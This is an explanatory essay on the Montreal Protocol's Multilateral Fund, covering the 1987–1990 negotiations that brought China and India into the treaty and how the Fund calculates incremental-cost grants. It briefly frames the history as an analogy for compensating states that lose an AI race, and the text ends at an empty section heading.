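# The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and the case for compensating states that lose an AI race

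## Why did the ozone treaty need to pay anyone?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), halons and other industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Every member state of the United Nations has joined it. Since 1991, developed countries have paid into the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

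Rich countries have rarely paid poorer ones to give up a useful technology, and people often cite the Fund as proof that money can buy cooperation. In a race between states to build advanced AI, the first to succeed might gain a large and lasting advantage, so a payment would have to persuade some state to accept losing. Whether the ozone case is a useful guide depends partly on what the money was for. The United States pushed hardest for the treaty and needed no payment. Its government estimated that it would gain from cutting its use of CFCs even if no other country cut its own.

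### What the chemicals did

Manufacturers adopted CFCs as refrigerants because the alternatives tended to be flammable or toxic. By the 1980s they also used CFCs in air conditioners, plastic foam and aerosol sprays, and to clean electronics. Halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, went mostly into fire extinguishers.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. At ground-level pressure, the whole ozone layer would be only about 3 millimeters thick, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). Even so, it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

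CFCs are so stable that they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that this chlorine would attack ozone. The simplest version of the cycle has two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and can repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Bromine from halons does the same more efficiently. Under the treaty's weighting, a tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten tonnes of the most common CFCs.

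Some CFCs last for a century or more, and winds spread them around the globe, so they do the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country releases them. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) *Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of four expert panels, estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would raise non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 percent and, in the long run, blind 100,000 more people worldwide through cataracts. The harm would differ from place to place. The extra skin cancer would fall mainly on light-skinned people, but cataracts, weaker immune systems and lower crop yields threatened everyone.

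### What the 1987 treaty required

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Protocol on September 16, 1987. Developed countries agreed to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to half from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons from about 1992. Later revisions added a complete phase-out.

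Article 5 of the treaty gave easier terms to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. These "Article 5 countries" could delay the cuts for ten years and, in the meantime, increase their use up to the same threshold to meet what the treaty called their "basic domestic needs". *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes the threshold as part of an effort to draw in states that would eventually have to take part.

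The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts the argument behind these terms in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Developing countries in general saw no reason to accept the same controls as the countries that had caused the problem. The grace period met part of that complaint, but it did not settle who would pay for new equipment and chemicals once the ten years ran out. The parties did not agree on a Fund until 1990.

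### Who gains when a country gives up CFCs

An intact ozone layer is a public good, meaning that nobody can stop a country from benefiting from it and one country's benefit leaves no less for others. Public goods invite free riding, or taking the benefit while leaving the cost to others. A country that keeps making cheap refrigerators with CFCs gets the full advantage, while the whole world shares the damage from its emissions. It also still benefits from the ozone that other countries' restraint has saved.

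Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country *c*, that its own people gain *b* from the ozone this saves, and that people elsewhere gain *B*. A government that considers only its own country's interest will act only if *b* is greater than *c*, but the world as a whole gains whenever *b* + *B* is greater than *c*. If *c* is between *b* and *b* + *B*, the country will refuse, and other countries can offer a side payment, a transfer that makes joining worthwhile for a country that would otherwise stay out. Any payment between *c* − *b* and *B* leaves both sides better off.

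The United States did not need to be paid to cut CFCs. In 1978, before any treaty was in force, it banned them as propellants in nonessential aerosols, and its production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent. Sunstein concludes that ozone was never a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which every party does best by defecting whatever the others do. That is convincing for the United States and the other countries that cut early, but it fits Western Europe less well. The European Community entered the negotiations wanting no more than a freeze, and Britain in particular was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers.

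Sunstein argues that the domestic benefits of cuts did not justify the costs for developing countries, so side payments were necessary. He suggests that skin color may be part of the reason, since people with dark skin have a much lower risk of skin cancer. This is probably only a small part of the explanation. UNEP's experts thought that eye damage and infectious disease would be most serious where they were already common, so poor countries would be harmed too. But the harm was decades away and hard to quantify, while the cost of changing chemicals would fall on young industries in countries where many people still lacked food and clean water. DeSombre notes that protecting the global atmosphere was a fairly low priority for these governments.

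### Small users with room to grow

The treaty could have left out developing countries if only their use at the time had mattered. UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption*, published in May 1990, put world use of the controlled CFCs and halons in 1986 at about 1,174,000 tonnes. Developing countries accounted for 145,560 tonnes of this, or 12.4 percent. Their figure is rough because UNEP had to estimate China's use and India had submitted incomplete data.

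According to the same report, developing countries that had joined the treaty by then accounted for 4.3 percent of world consumption, and those that had not, including China and India, accounted for 8.1 percent. So about two-thirds of the developing world's consumption was still outside the agreement nearly three years after the first signatures.

The worry was that developing countries would use more chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as their economies grew. In *Projections of Consumption of Products Using Chlorofluorocarbons in Developing Countries* (1987), Kohler, Haaga and Camm of RAND, an American research institute, measured how ownership of cars and refrigerators, imports of air-conditioning machinery and the use of aerosols rose with income per person. They then applied those relationships to forecasts of each developing country's income and population in 2000. In *CFC abatement* (1990),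 Rosencranz and Milligan looked at India in detail and warned that CFC use could increase greatly within a decade if developing countries met the demand for products that relied on the chemicals.

China and India had about 1.85 billion people between them in 1986. At the treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used about 555,000 tonnes a year, close to half of what the whole world used that year. Developed countries would have cut about 514,000 tonnes by halving all their use. China and India could therefore have offset most or all of that cut without breaking the agreement. These figures leave aside the treaty's weights for different chemicals.

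That is a limit, not a forecast. Developing countries used about 40 grams per person in 1986, and their use would have had to grow by more than 20 percent a year to reach 300 grams within ten years. Some evidence from the time was also less alarming than the talk about a refrigerator in every Chinese kitchen. UNEP's panels assumed that developing countries, including China and India, would make 30 percent more domestic refrigerators every year. They still expected those refrigerators to need an amount of CFCs in 2000 equal to less than 2 percent of the world's 1986 consumption. The panels assumed that 60 percent of the refrigerant would be recycled, and they left out air conditioning, foam, solvents and aerosols. Still, their estimate suggests that the danger lay further off than 2000, and in the whole range of products that people buy as they get richer.

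Small users of CFCs could also become large ones if only the rich countries restricted the chemicals, because manufacturers could move production to countries that had not joined the treaty. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, gave this as a reason for wanting as many countries as possible to join. The treaty partly addressed the problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

### What the treaty was worth to the United States

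The Reagan administration was divided over the treaty in the spring of 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted strong controls, and the Office of Management and Budget was skeptical. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), which accompanies a set of declassified documents, a cost-benefit analysis by the president's own economists helped settle the dispute. One of them, Thomas Moore of the Council of Economic Advisers, summarized the health figures in a May 1987 memo, *Ozone Background Paper*. A freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive then or born by 2075. A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700.

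The best-known figures come from the EPA analysis of August 1988, which appeared after the Senate had approved the treaty. The agency first projected how much CFC and halon the world would use without controls, assuming that use would rise with income until 2050 and then level off. It then used an atmospheric model to estimate the resulting ozone loss, which reached 50 percent or more by the end of the 21st century. The EPA estimated that the extra ultraviolet radiation would cause additional illness in the United States, including about 3.7 million more deaths from skin cancer among people born before 2075. It valued each death avoided at $3 million, added smaller sums for cataracts, crops, fisheries, plastics and sea-level rise, and discounted future values at 2 percent a year. To estimate the costs, engineers worked out product by product what it would take to replace, recycle or do without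 the chemicals.

| Policy | Benefits to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | Costs to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on CFCs only | 3,314 | 7 |
| The 1987 treaty: CFCs cut by half, halons frozen | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

The bottom row supports the claim that the treaty's cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had acted alone, since benefits exceed costs by about 65 to 1. The comparison covers only the original 50 percent cut, not the complete phase-out that the parties adopted later.

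There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Almost all of the benefit is the value of avoided cancer deaths, many of them far in the future, so the result is very sensitive to the discount rate. When the EPA raised the rate from 2 to 6 percent, the ratio for the treaty fell from about 170 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The cost figure depends on the assumption that industry would adopt substitutes quickly. Sunstein allows that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. His own rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study, includes only 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths between 1987 and 2060. That is far fewer than the EPA expected for the United States alone, although the EPA counted over a much longer period, including the decades in which it expected the worst ozone loss. Even the world estimate shows a net benefit of around $900 billion.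 Only a very large error would make the treaty a bad deal for the United States, and in any case the administration acted on what its officials believed in 1987.

The table also helps to explain why a country in this position would pay others to join. A freeze alone captures 93 percent of the treaty's benefit, and Moore's figures have the same shape. In these projections, most of the damage came from growth in the use of CFCs and comparatively little from what the world was already using. Growth was what the United States could not stop by itself. Sunstein reports the corresponding ozone projections:

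| Year | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% of ozone lost | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone, the United States would only have delayed ozone depletion, because other countries' emissions would have cancelled nearly all of the gain by 2100. On the EPA's figures, the treaty was worth about $2.2 trillion more to Americans than unilateral action, and the costs to American industry were the same $21 billion either way.

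Only part of that $2.2 trillion depended on developing countries, since Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union were also large users. But the EPA assumed substantial participation by other nations in its estimate of the treaty's benefits, and Sunstein singles out developing countries as the increasingly important source of emissions in the long run. The United States could have paid a great deal for their participation and the treaty would still have been a bargain, which gave China and India considerable leverage while they stayed out.

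## How did developing countries win the Fund between 1987 and 1990?

In 1987 the developed countries promised to help poorer ones but did not commit to a particular sum. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the original Article 5's two paragraphs on aid beside the text that replaced them. In the original paragraphs, the parties undertook to "facilitate access" to safe substitutes and technology for developing countries that joined, and to "facilitate" subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for using them. No institution would collect the money. A developing country that received nothing would still have to make its cuts after its ten-year grace period ended.

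China and India refused to join on those terms. In March 1989 both attended a British government conference on ozone in London. According to a newspaper report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, they challenged the industrialized countries to set up a fund that would pay for the switch to more expensive chemicals, and indicated that they would find it difficult to sign until one existed.

New scientific findings strengthened the developing countries' position. By 1989 researchers had established that CFCs and halons were a primary cause of the hole that opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. That May, Robert Watson, an American atmospheric scientist, told the parties that chlorine in the atmosphere would roughly double, to more than 6 parts per billion, even if every country obeyed the 1987 treaty. The developed countries now wanted to eliminate CFCs, which made the absence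 of two very large countries from the treaty a bigger problem for them. Elimination also meant asking those two countries to give up much more than they had already refused to.

### Helsinki and Nairobi, 1989

The treaty's members held their first formal meeting in Helsinki from May 2 to 5, 1989. Every delegation accepted that developing countries needed assistance, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989). One delegation, evidently Norway's, offered 0.1 percent of its national income, or 600 million Norwegian kroner a year, for an international climate fund if other industrialized countries did the same. Some delegates wanted companies to give away the technology for making substitutes.

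The members could not yet agree on a fund. UNEP's *Decision I/13* set up a working group to develop funding mechanisms "which do not exclude the possibility of an international Fund", wording that committed nobody to creating one. The members also allowed non-members to take part in the working groups, so China and India, which had come to Helsinki only as observers, could help negotiate the terms on which they would later join.

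The group first discussed money in Nairobi in August. Several delegations thought they knew too little about the costs to choose a funding mechanism. The developing countries wanted a trust fund immediately, and the group agreed to work on the costs and the mechanism at the same time. Some delegations also opposed a special "window" at an existing lending institution, because donors might fund it with money they would otherwise have given as ordinary aid.

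The most consequential agreement in Nairobi was that only developing countries that had joined the treaty should receive support. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) records general agreement on this, although one delegation worried that turning away a non-member that wanted to stop using CFCs would be counterproductive. The group recognized two purposes for the money, which were to compensate countries for the extra cost of changing chemicals and to give them a reason to join.

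Delegates received estimates of the total cost at the group's next session on finance, in Geneva in February and March 1990. Consultants' lowest estimate for all developing countries was $1.8 billion over 10 to 18 years. A preliminary study for India alone, described in UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990), estimated the cost up to 2010 at $1.2 billion, after discounting future costs at 8 percent a year. The figure fell to $120 million if India could keep using CFCs to refill its existing equipment. Delegates also noted that the study assumed substitutes would waste a lot of energy and left out savings from recycling.

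A tenfold range for one country was a poor basis for a budget and a reason for donors to avoid any open-ended promise. The group still accepted that developing countries needed some kind of fund or financial mechanism, and that the money should be additional to existing aid.

### The American objection

The United States broke with that consensus when the group returned to Geneva on May 9. Time and other news outlets identified the delegation, though UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990) does not. The American delegates supported financial help for developing countries, provided it came from the World Bank's existing resources. Any further contributions from donors would be voluntary. A White House spokesman, Roman Popadiuk, said that the administration opposed a separate $100 million fund and thought it "more sensible to use existing institutions", according to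 an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990).

A World Bank spokesman said that the bank lacked the resources for the program, and its representative in Geneva told the delegates that it could take responsibility only if it received additional funding. Every other delegation that spoke on the issue supported additional money. China and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, expressed "deep dismay" and urged the Americans to reconsider quickly. *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, accused the administration of abandoning commitments it had already made.

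The expense can hardly explain the objection. An administration official put the American share at $25 million. The United States had begun taxing the manufacture of CFCs in January and expected to raise $400 million from the tax in 1990. By the EPA's estimates, the benefits of worldwide cuts were thousands of times larger than either figure.

Fear of setting a precedent is a better explanation. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, had told the Nairobi session that its work would probably provide "the blueprint" for paying countries to control greenhouse gases. The Norwegian offer had been for a climate fund from the start. In Geneva that May, Tolba described a World Bank proposal for a facility of more than $1.2 billion for ozone, climate, biological diversity and water. President George H. W. Bush had just argued that action on global warming should wait for more research. A government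 with that view could see a $25 million payment as the first installment of a much larger bill. This is partly an inference, but the conditions the administration attached when it gave way support it.

The United States gave way on June 15, twelve days before the parties were due to meet in London. In his *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu* (1990), John Sununu announced that it would propose a fund after all, with the World Bank in charge, in a "nonprecedential framework". He said that any such fund required adequate scientific evidence of the problem's causes and effects, strong evidence that the planned steps would work, and a reasonable and predictable cost. Ozone met all three criteria, which implied that climate change did not.

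Officials gave several reasons for the change. In an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990), one said that refusing to help would alienate China and India and keep them from signing. Tolba had warned that week that the American position could unravel the whole treaty. Presidential aides quoted in Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush Part II* (2015) said that chemical company executives had urged Bush to support the fund, which would in effect give countries such as India money to buy new American products. The aides also said that Secretary of State James Baker had warned that the dispute was complicating relations with European allies.

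Most of these officials were anonymous, and their accounts do not establish which pressure mattered most. But the accounts suggest that the bargaining power of the countries that stayed out was not the only cause of the reversal, since some of the money would come back to firms in the donor country, and those firms had lobbied for it.

### What the parties agreed in London

Fifty-four parties to the Protocol attended the London meeting from June 27 to 29, 1990, along with 42 states that had not joined, including China and India. Tolba reminded them that two of the countries outside the Protocol were home to more than a third of humanity. He said such countries needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase" of industrial development.

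The parties agreed by consensus to phase out CFCs by 2000, and halons by the same date except for essential uses. They added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the list of controlled substances. They also rewrote Article 10, which had dealt only with technical assistance, to create a financial mechanism with the Multilateral Fund at its center. Under paragraph 1 of the new article, reproduced in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries so that they can comply, and donors' contributions must be "additional to other financial transfers" to those countries.

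Donor countries divide the Fund's costs according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, with a limit of 25 percent for any one country. For the first three years, the United States' share was $40 million, and Japan's, the second largest, was about $21 million.

An amendment to the treaty could take effect only after at least 20 parties ratified it, and this one did not enter into force until August 10, 1992. To avoid the wait, the parties adopted the same terms in a separate decision, UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which set up an interim Fund from January 1, 1991.

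Developing countries also wanted protection in case the donors failed to pay. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) shows that in May Tolba had circulated a draft that made developing countries' obligation to obey the controls "subject to" financial assistance and technology transfer. On a plain reading, a country that received no help would have had no duty to comply with the controls. The parties adopted a softer version in three paragraphs of Article 5.

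Under Article 5(5), whether developing countries can meet their obligations, and whether they do, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial cooperation and technology transfer. This wording links compliance to support without making the obligation itself conditional on it. Articles 5(6) and 5(7) set out what happens if support falls short.

An Article 5 country might be unable to freeze its CFC use on time because the Fund has not paid to convert its factories. Under Article 5(6), it can notify the treaty's secretariat that it has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because the support was inadequate. The secretariat sends the notice to all the parties, which must consider it at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action". Under Article 5(7), nobody may use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country in the meantime, and the parties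 can extend this protection at the meeting.

So the country can have its case heard and is temporarily protected, but it cannot release itself from the treaty. It has to show that it tried and that it failed because it lacked support. Extending the protection requires a majority of the donor countries and a majority of the recipients, so the donors could refuse. Chris Patten, the British environment secretary, who had chaired the London meeting, described the arrangement to Parliament in modest terms, saying that a country that felt it had too little support could discuss the issue with the other parties "to find a solution" (Hansard, 1990).

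The timing gave developing countries more security than these paragraphs alone. The Fund would start paying in 1991, but their first freeze on CFCs was not due until 1999. If donors stopped paying early, developing countries would know years before they had to make any cuts.

### A Fund that could grow

The parties set the size of the interim Fund in its terms of reference, an appendix to Decision II/8. It would have $160 million for 1991 to 1993, "which could be raised by up to $80 million" during that period "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The usual description of the Fund as $160 million rising to $240 million is therefore correct, but $240 million was a maximum. The parties named no countries, though those present knew which absent ones were large enough to matter. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had opened the meeting by offering at least $9 million,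 rising to $15 million "if other major consumers joined the Protocol".

The arrangement tied money to membership in two ways. Only parties to the Protocol could receive grants, so China and India, the largest countries that had not joined, would get nothing unless they did. Donors also did not have to raise the full $240 million before they knew whether those two countries would join.

The extra money also partly protected the developing countries that had already joined, such as Mexico and Egypt, which gave them less reason to resent newcomers. Countries still outside the treaty accounted for about two-thirds of the developing world's use of controlled substances. If they had all joined and the Fund had stayed at $160 million, the money available per tonne would have fallen by about two-thirds. With the additional $80 million, it would have fallen by about half.

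None of this guaranteed China or India any particular amount. The parties reserved no share for them, and even the enlarged Fund was only a fifth of the higher estimate for India's costs up to 2010. One non-member pointed out in London that the interim Fund would last only three years, but said it would seriously consider joining anyway. A country that joined relied on donors to renew the Fund after 1993, and Articles 5(5) to 5(7) gave it some recourse if they did not.

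### What each side gave up

The United States dropped its demand that the help come from existing World Bank resources. It also failed to get the control it wanted. EPA head William Reilly asked for permanent American representation on the Fund's Executive Committee in his *Opening Statement at the Second Meeting of Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The United States got a seat on the first committee, but the terms of reference gave no country a permanent one. The World Bank became one of several agencies that carry out the Fund's work under the committee, which has equal numbers of donor and recipient members.

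In return, the donors limited their liability with the word "agreed". The Fund would pay a developing country only for costs in categories that the parties had accepted, and the Executive Committee would judge the larger claims. The list of categories had already narrowed during the negotiations. In Nairobi it had included lost jobs, with a note that these would be hard to measure, but the working group had removed them by May 1990.

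Developing countries also accepted a much stricter treaty. The 1987 terms would eventually have required them to halve their use of CFCs. The London terms required them to stop using CFCs by 2010, ten years after the developed countries, and added controls on two more chemicals. Developing countries did not get free technology or the "subject to" wording of Tolba's draft.

The parties included the clause on precedent to accommodate the United States. Tolba's May drafts had no such clause, but in London the parties added a tenth paragraph to Article 10, under which the mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. Reilly had asked for stronger wording, telling the meeting that the program "should not be viewed as a precedent for any other issues". The adopted clause neither requires a similar fund for other issues nor rules one out.

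The administration got more of its argument into the treaty's preamble, where the parties noted that the funds needed were "predictable", that they could be expected to make "a substantial difference", and that ozone depletion was a "scientifically established problem". These were Sununu's three criteria. A country that later wanted money for another problem would have to show that its request met the same tests.

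The wording protected the United States against a legal claim, but it did not stop other governments from drawing the comparison. Many delegations said in London that they hoped success on ozone would lead to action on climate change, and Patten told Parliament much the same a few days later.

### China and India join

India and China both responded on the last day of the meeting. India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, that the new text "met many of their concerns", and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative said only that "useful progress had been made" and that he would recommend ratification. Neither mentioned a sum of money in the remarks UNEP recorded, and India's complaint of discrimination was about more than cost.

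China joined the Protocol on June 14, 1991, and India on June 19, 1992. Both joined before January 1993, when members had to stop exporting the original controlled substances to countries outside the treaty, so the timing does not prove that the Fund persuaded them. Other countries were joining too, and 17 countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

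The industrial countries then added the money they had made contingent on China and India joining. The environmental group Friends of the Earth included an item headed "Size of Fund Will Change Due to China's Ratification" in its newsletter on the parties' June 1991 meeting. In November 1992, five months after India joined, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported the industrial countries' commitment as the full $240 million.

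## How does the Fund decide what to pay?

In London the donors promised to meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". An incremental cost is what a firm or country spends on switching to a permitted chemical, beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator maker has to replace a worn-out production line, for example, the incremental cost is only how much more a CFC-free line costs than an ordinary one. Working out that difference takes judgment, and the parties gave the job to the Fund's Executive Committee.

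### The path of a request

A request usually begins in the national ozone office, the small government unit that manages a developing country's phase-out. The office works with one of four implementing agencies: the World Bank, UNEP, the United Nations Development Programme or the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Kelly (2004) traced the process for the World Bank's evaluation department in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*.

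The government and its agency first drew up a country program, which set out who made and used the chemicals, what could replace them and how quickly, and what laws the country would need. Many early programs were weak. Governments felt little commitment to them, which later delayed projects.

The agency then helped prepare proposals for individual factories. At the World Bank, an outside specialist had to sign an opinion on both the technology and the amount requested. Environmental groups objected that some of these specialists had close ties to companies that sold the substitutes.

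The proposal next went to the Fund's Secretariat, a small staff in Montreal. According to Kelly, the Secretariat often reduced the sum because many of the costs were not incremental. The Executive Committee made the final decision by consensus. COWIconsult, a Danish firm that evaluated the Fund in 1995, found that this review kept out ineligible costs and so left money for more projects.

Once the Committee approves a project, UNEP, as the Multilateral Fund's treasurer, pays the agency. The World Bank usually passed the money through a financial institution in the recipient country. It gave the institution a small advance and topped it up after checking the documents for each payment, so only the advance was at risk.

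The agencies charge for their work. At its meetings in December 2024 and May 2025, the Committee approved $153.4 million, including $16.9 million for the agencies' support costs, according to the Multilateral Fund (2025).

The Fund gives nearly all its money as grants. Donors and recipients argued for years over whether to use loans as well. In July 2026 the Committee approved two revolving funds for energy-efficient cooling, one in Thailand and one shared by Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. Together they are worth about $44 million (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). Borrowers will repay the money, which will eventually return to the Multilateral Fund.

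### The formula

At the London meeting, the parties adopted a list of costs the Fund can pay. UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* covers the production of substitutes, their use in manufacturing, and final users' equipment. A manufacturer can claim for new machinery, patents, royalties, retraining and research, and for higher running costs such as more expensive raw materials. The Fund pays the running costs only for a transition period. Evaluators must choose the most cost-effective option, avoid counting any cost twice and account for savings.

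The Fund also excludes the share of a firm that belongs to companies from developed countries, since its purpose is to help developing ones. The basic calculation for a factory is therefore:

Grant = (extra capital cost + extra operating cost for a limited period − savings) × (1 − foreign-owned share)

The Committee then compares the grant with a ceiling in dollars per kilogram of the chemical that the factory will stop using each year. Its newest ceilings, which apply to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), date from December 2024, and it had been discussing the funding rules since 2017. HFCs replaced CFCs in many products and do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate, so the parties added them to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

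| Type of manufacturing | Ceiling on the grant ($ per kg) | Limit on operating costs within it ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigeration | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Residential air conditioning | 13.60 | 7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |

Take an imaginary factory that uses 50,000 kilograms of HFCs a year to make foam. A foreign company owns 20 percent of it.

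| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $400,000 |
| Extra running costs of $100,000 a year for two years | $200,000 |
| Savings | −$50,000 |
| Net extra cost | $550,000 |
| Foreign-owned share (20 percent) | −$110,000 |
| Grant | $440,000 |

The grant is $8.80 per kilogram, just under the $9 ceiling for foam. Before the deduction for foreign ownership, the running costs are $4 per kilogram, which is also within the limit.

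If local investors owned the whole factory, the grant would be $550,000, or $11 per kilogram. The ceiling would reduce it to $450,000, and the owners would have to pay the other $100,000 themselves. Kelly notes that the Fund's method assumes conversion will cost the firm nothing overall, but this fails when a firm's costs exceed the ceiling. It can also fail because modern equipment may leave the firm better off, by making it more competitive or increasing its exports.

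A single ceiling would favor large factories, which spread their fixed costs over more kilograms. In its first decade the Fund concentrated on large users that were easy to find and left many small firms for later. Foam makers that use 20 tonnes of HFCs or less can now receive 40 percent above the ordinary ceiling, or $12.60 per kilogram. Refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use 15 tonnes or less can receive 32 percent more. A firm cannot claim these higher rates if a multinational company, even one from a developing country, owns any part of it.

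The Committee also has to avoid rewarding firms for building factories that use the chemicals. For most developing countries, HFC capacity installed after January 1, 2020 is ineligible for funding, while for a group with later deadlines the cut-off is January 1, 2024. Without a cut-off, a firm could install HFC equipment expecting that the Fund would soon pay to replace it.

Firms that replaced older chemicals with HFCs can still receive money, even if the Fund paid for that earlier change. Donors may therefore pay twice to convert the same factory, because the parties later decided to restrict HFCs.

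The factory formula is of little use in countries that have no such manufacturers and use the chemicals mainly to repair refrigerators and air conditioners. The Committee sets lump sums for these countries instead. A country that uses less than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year for servicing can receive $135,000 to meet the treaty's first 10 percent cut, and one that uses between 300 and 360 tonnes can receive $360,000. The money pays for activities such as training technicians and customs officers, which even the smallest country needs.

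### From single factories to national plans

The early Fund mostly paid to convert factories one at a time. This worked poorly in a growing economy, because one firm could give up CFCs while another opened or expanded. China's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997, according to the World Bank (2014). During part of that period, the bank's projects there converted individual companies, which was slow and expensive and gave the government no control over the national total.

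In 1997 the bank and the Chinese government began to plan by sector instead. They started with halons and eventually covered ten sectors, with $440 million from the Fund. Each year, firms bid by stating how much of a chemical they would give up and what it would cost. The firms with the lowest cost per kilogram won contracts. A firm that exaggerated its costs risked losing to a competitor, so officials had less need to detect every inflated claim. Payment depended on performance, and inspectors certified that firms had dismantled their old equipment.

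The Committee extended this approach to the Fund as a whole in 2001. Under a national or sector plan, a government commits to a series of reductions. The Committee approves a total sum in principle and releases it in instalments, called tranches. To get each tranche, the government must report how it used the last one and submit a plan for the next. Once the Committee has paid to eliminate a quantity of a chemical, it deducts that quantity from the amount for which the country can still claim funding.

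One such agreement, published by the Multilateral Fund, covers hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs and replaced them in many uses. Before the Committee releases an instalment, the government must confirm that it has an enforceable system of licenses and quotas for imports and, where relevant, production and exports. The system must be able to keep the country within the treaty's limits. The government therefore has to control firms that receive no grant as well as those that do.

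India's HCFC plan shows how the stages fit together. According to UNDP, the first stage eliminated about 342 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. About 311 of those were HCFC-141b, which manufacturers used to make foam. The Committee then approved $44.9 million plus the agencies' costs for the second stage, and a formal agreement on further cuts in national consumption. The Multilateral Fund's *A firsthand account* (2025) reports that India has since banned HCFC-141b completely, several years ahead of schedule.

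The Multilateral Fund has separate guidelines for verifying a country's consumption and its production. For the smallest users of HFCs, the Committee allows up to $30,000 for each verification, which is substantial compared with a grant of $135,000. It does not check all of these countries every year.

Instalments protect donors better than a single upfront payment, because the Committee can withhold money if a country falls behind. They also give the recipient a reason to keep cooperating while payments remain. But Kelly points out that national plans make it harder to follow each project. The Committee gave up some of that detail in return for a commitment on the country's total.

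### Paying chemical makers to close

A foam factory can switch chemicals and keep selling foam, but a factory that makes CFCs may have to close, which calls for a different kind of payment. The 1990 list allowed for this by including the cost of "premature retirement or enforced idleness" for plants that nobody converts or replaces.

China had become the world's largest producer of CFCs after developed countries stopped making them. The Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over 11 years to end production of 45,000 tonnes a year. It agreed to pay India $82 million to end production of about 22,000 tonnes. Business Standard (1999) reported that June that India's sum had "finally been settled". The World Bank's *India* (2001) outlines the Indian project, which involved annual production quotas, verification and an independent audit.

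These sums equal about $3.30 per kilogram of annual production in China and $3.70 in India. The similarity suggests that the two governments used a similar benchmark in their negotiations, although differences between the factories and the deadlines also affected the prices.

China closed its last six CFC plants on July 1, 2007, two and a half years before the treaty required it. The Fund helped pay for the early closure, since one of the ten sector plans was for an accelerated phase-out of CFCs and halons.

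The Committee later reached a larger agreement with China on HCFCs, worth up to $385 million. According to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*, China agreed to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses. The treaty does not limit HCFCs used as feedstock, a raw material consumed in making other chemicals. A plant could therefore have taken the money and kept making the same substance for a different customer. To prevent this, China also agreed that plants receiving money would not switch to feedstock production.

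The agreement also covered idle capacity, which owners could otherwise have brought back into use. In September 2014 China announced the closure of five production lines. The closures ended 58,864 tonnes of production but removed 88,000 tonnes of capacity, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014). Payments and checks have continued since. At a meeting in December 2024, the Committee considered a verification report on China's 2023 HCFC production and approved another instalment.

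### What the Fund does not compensate

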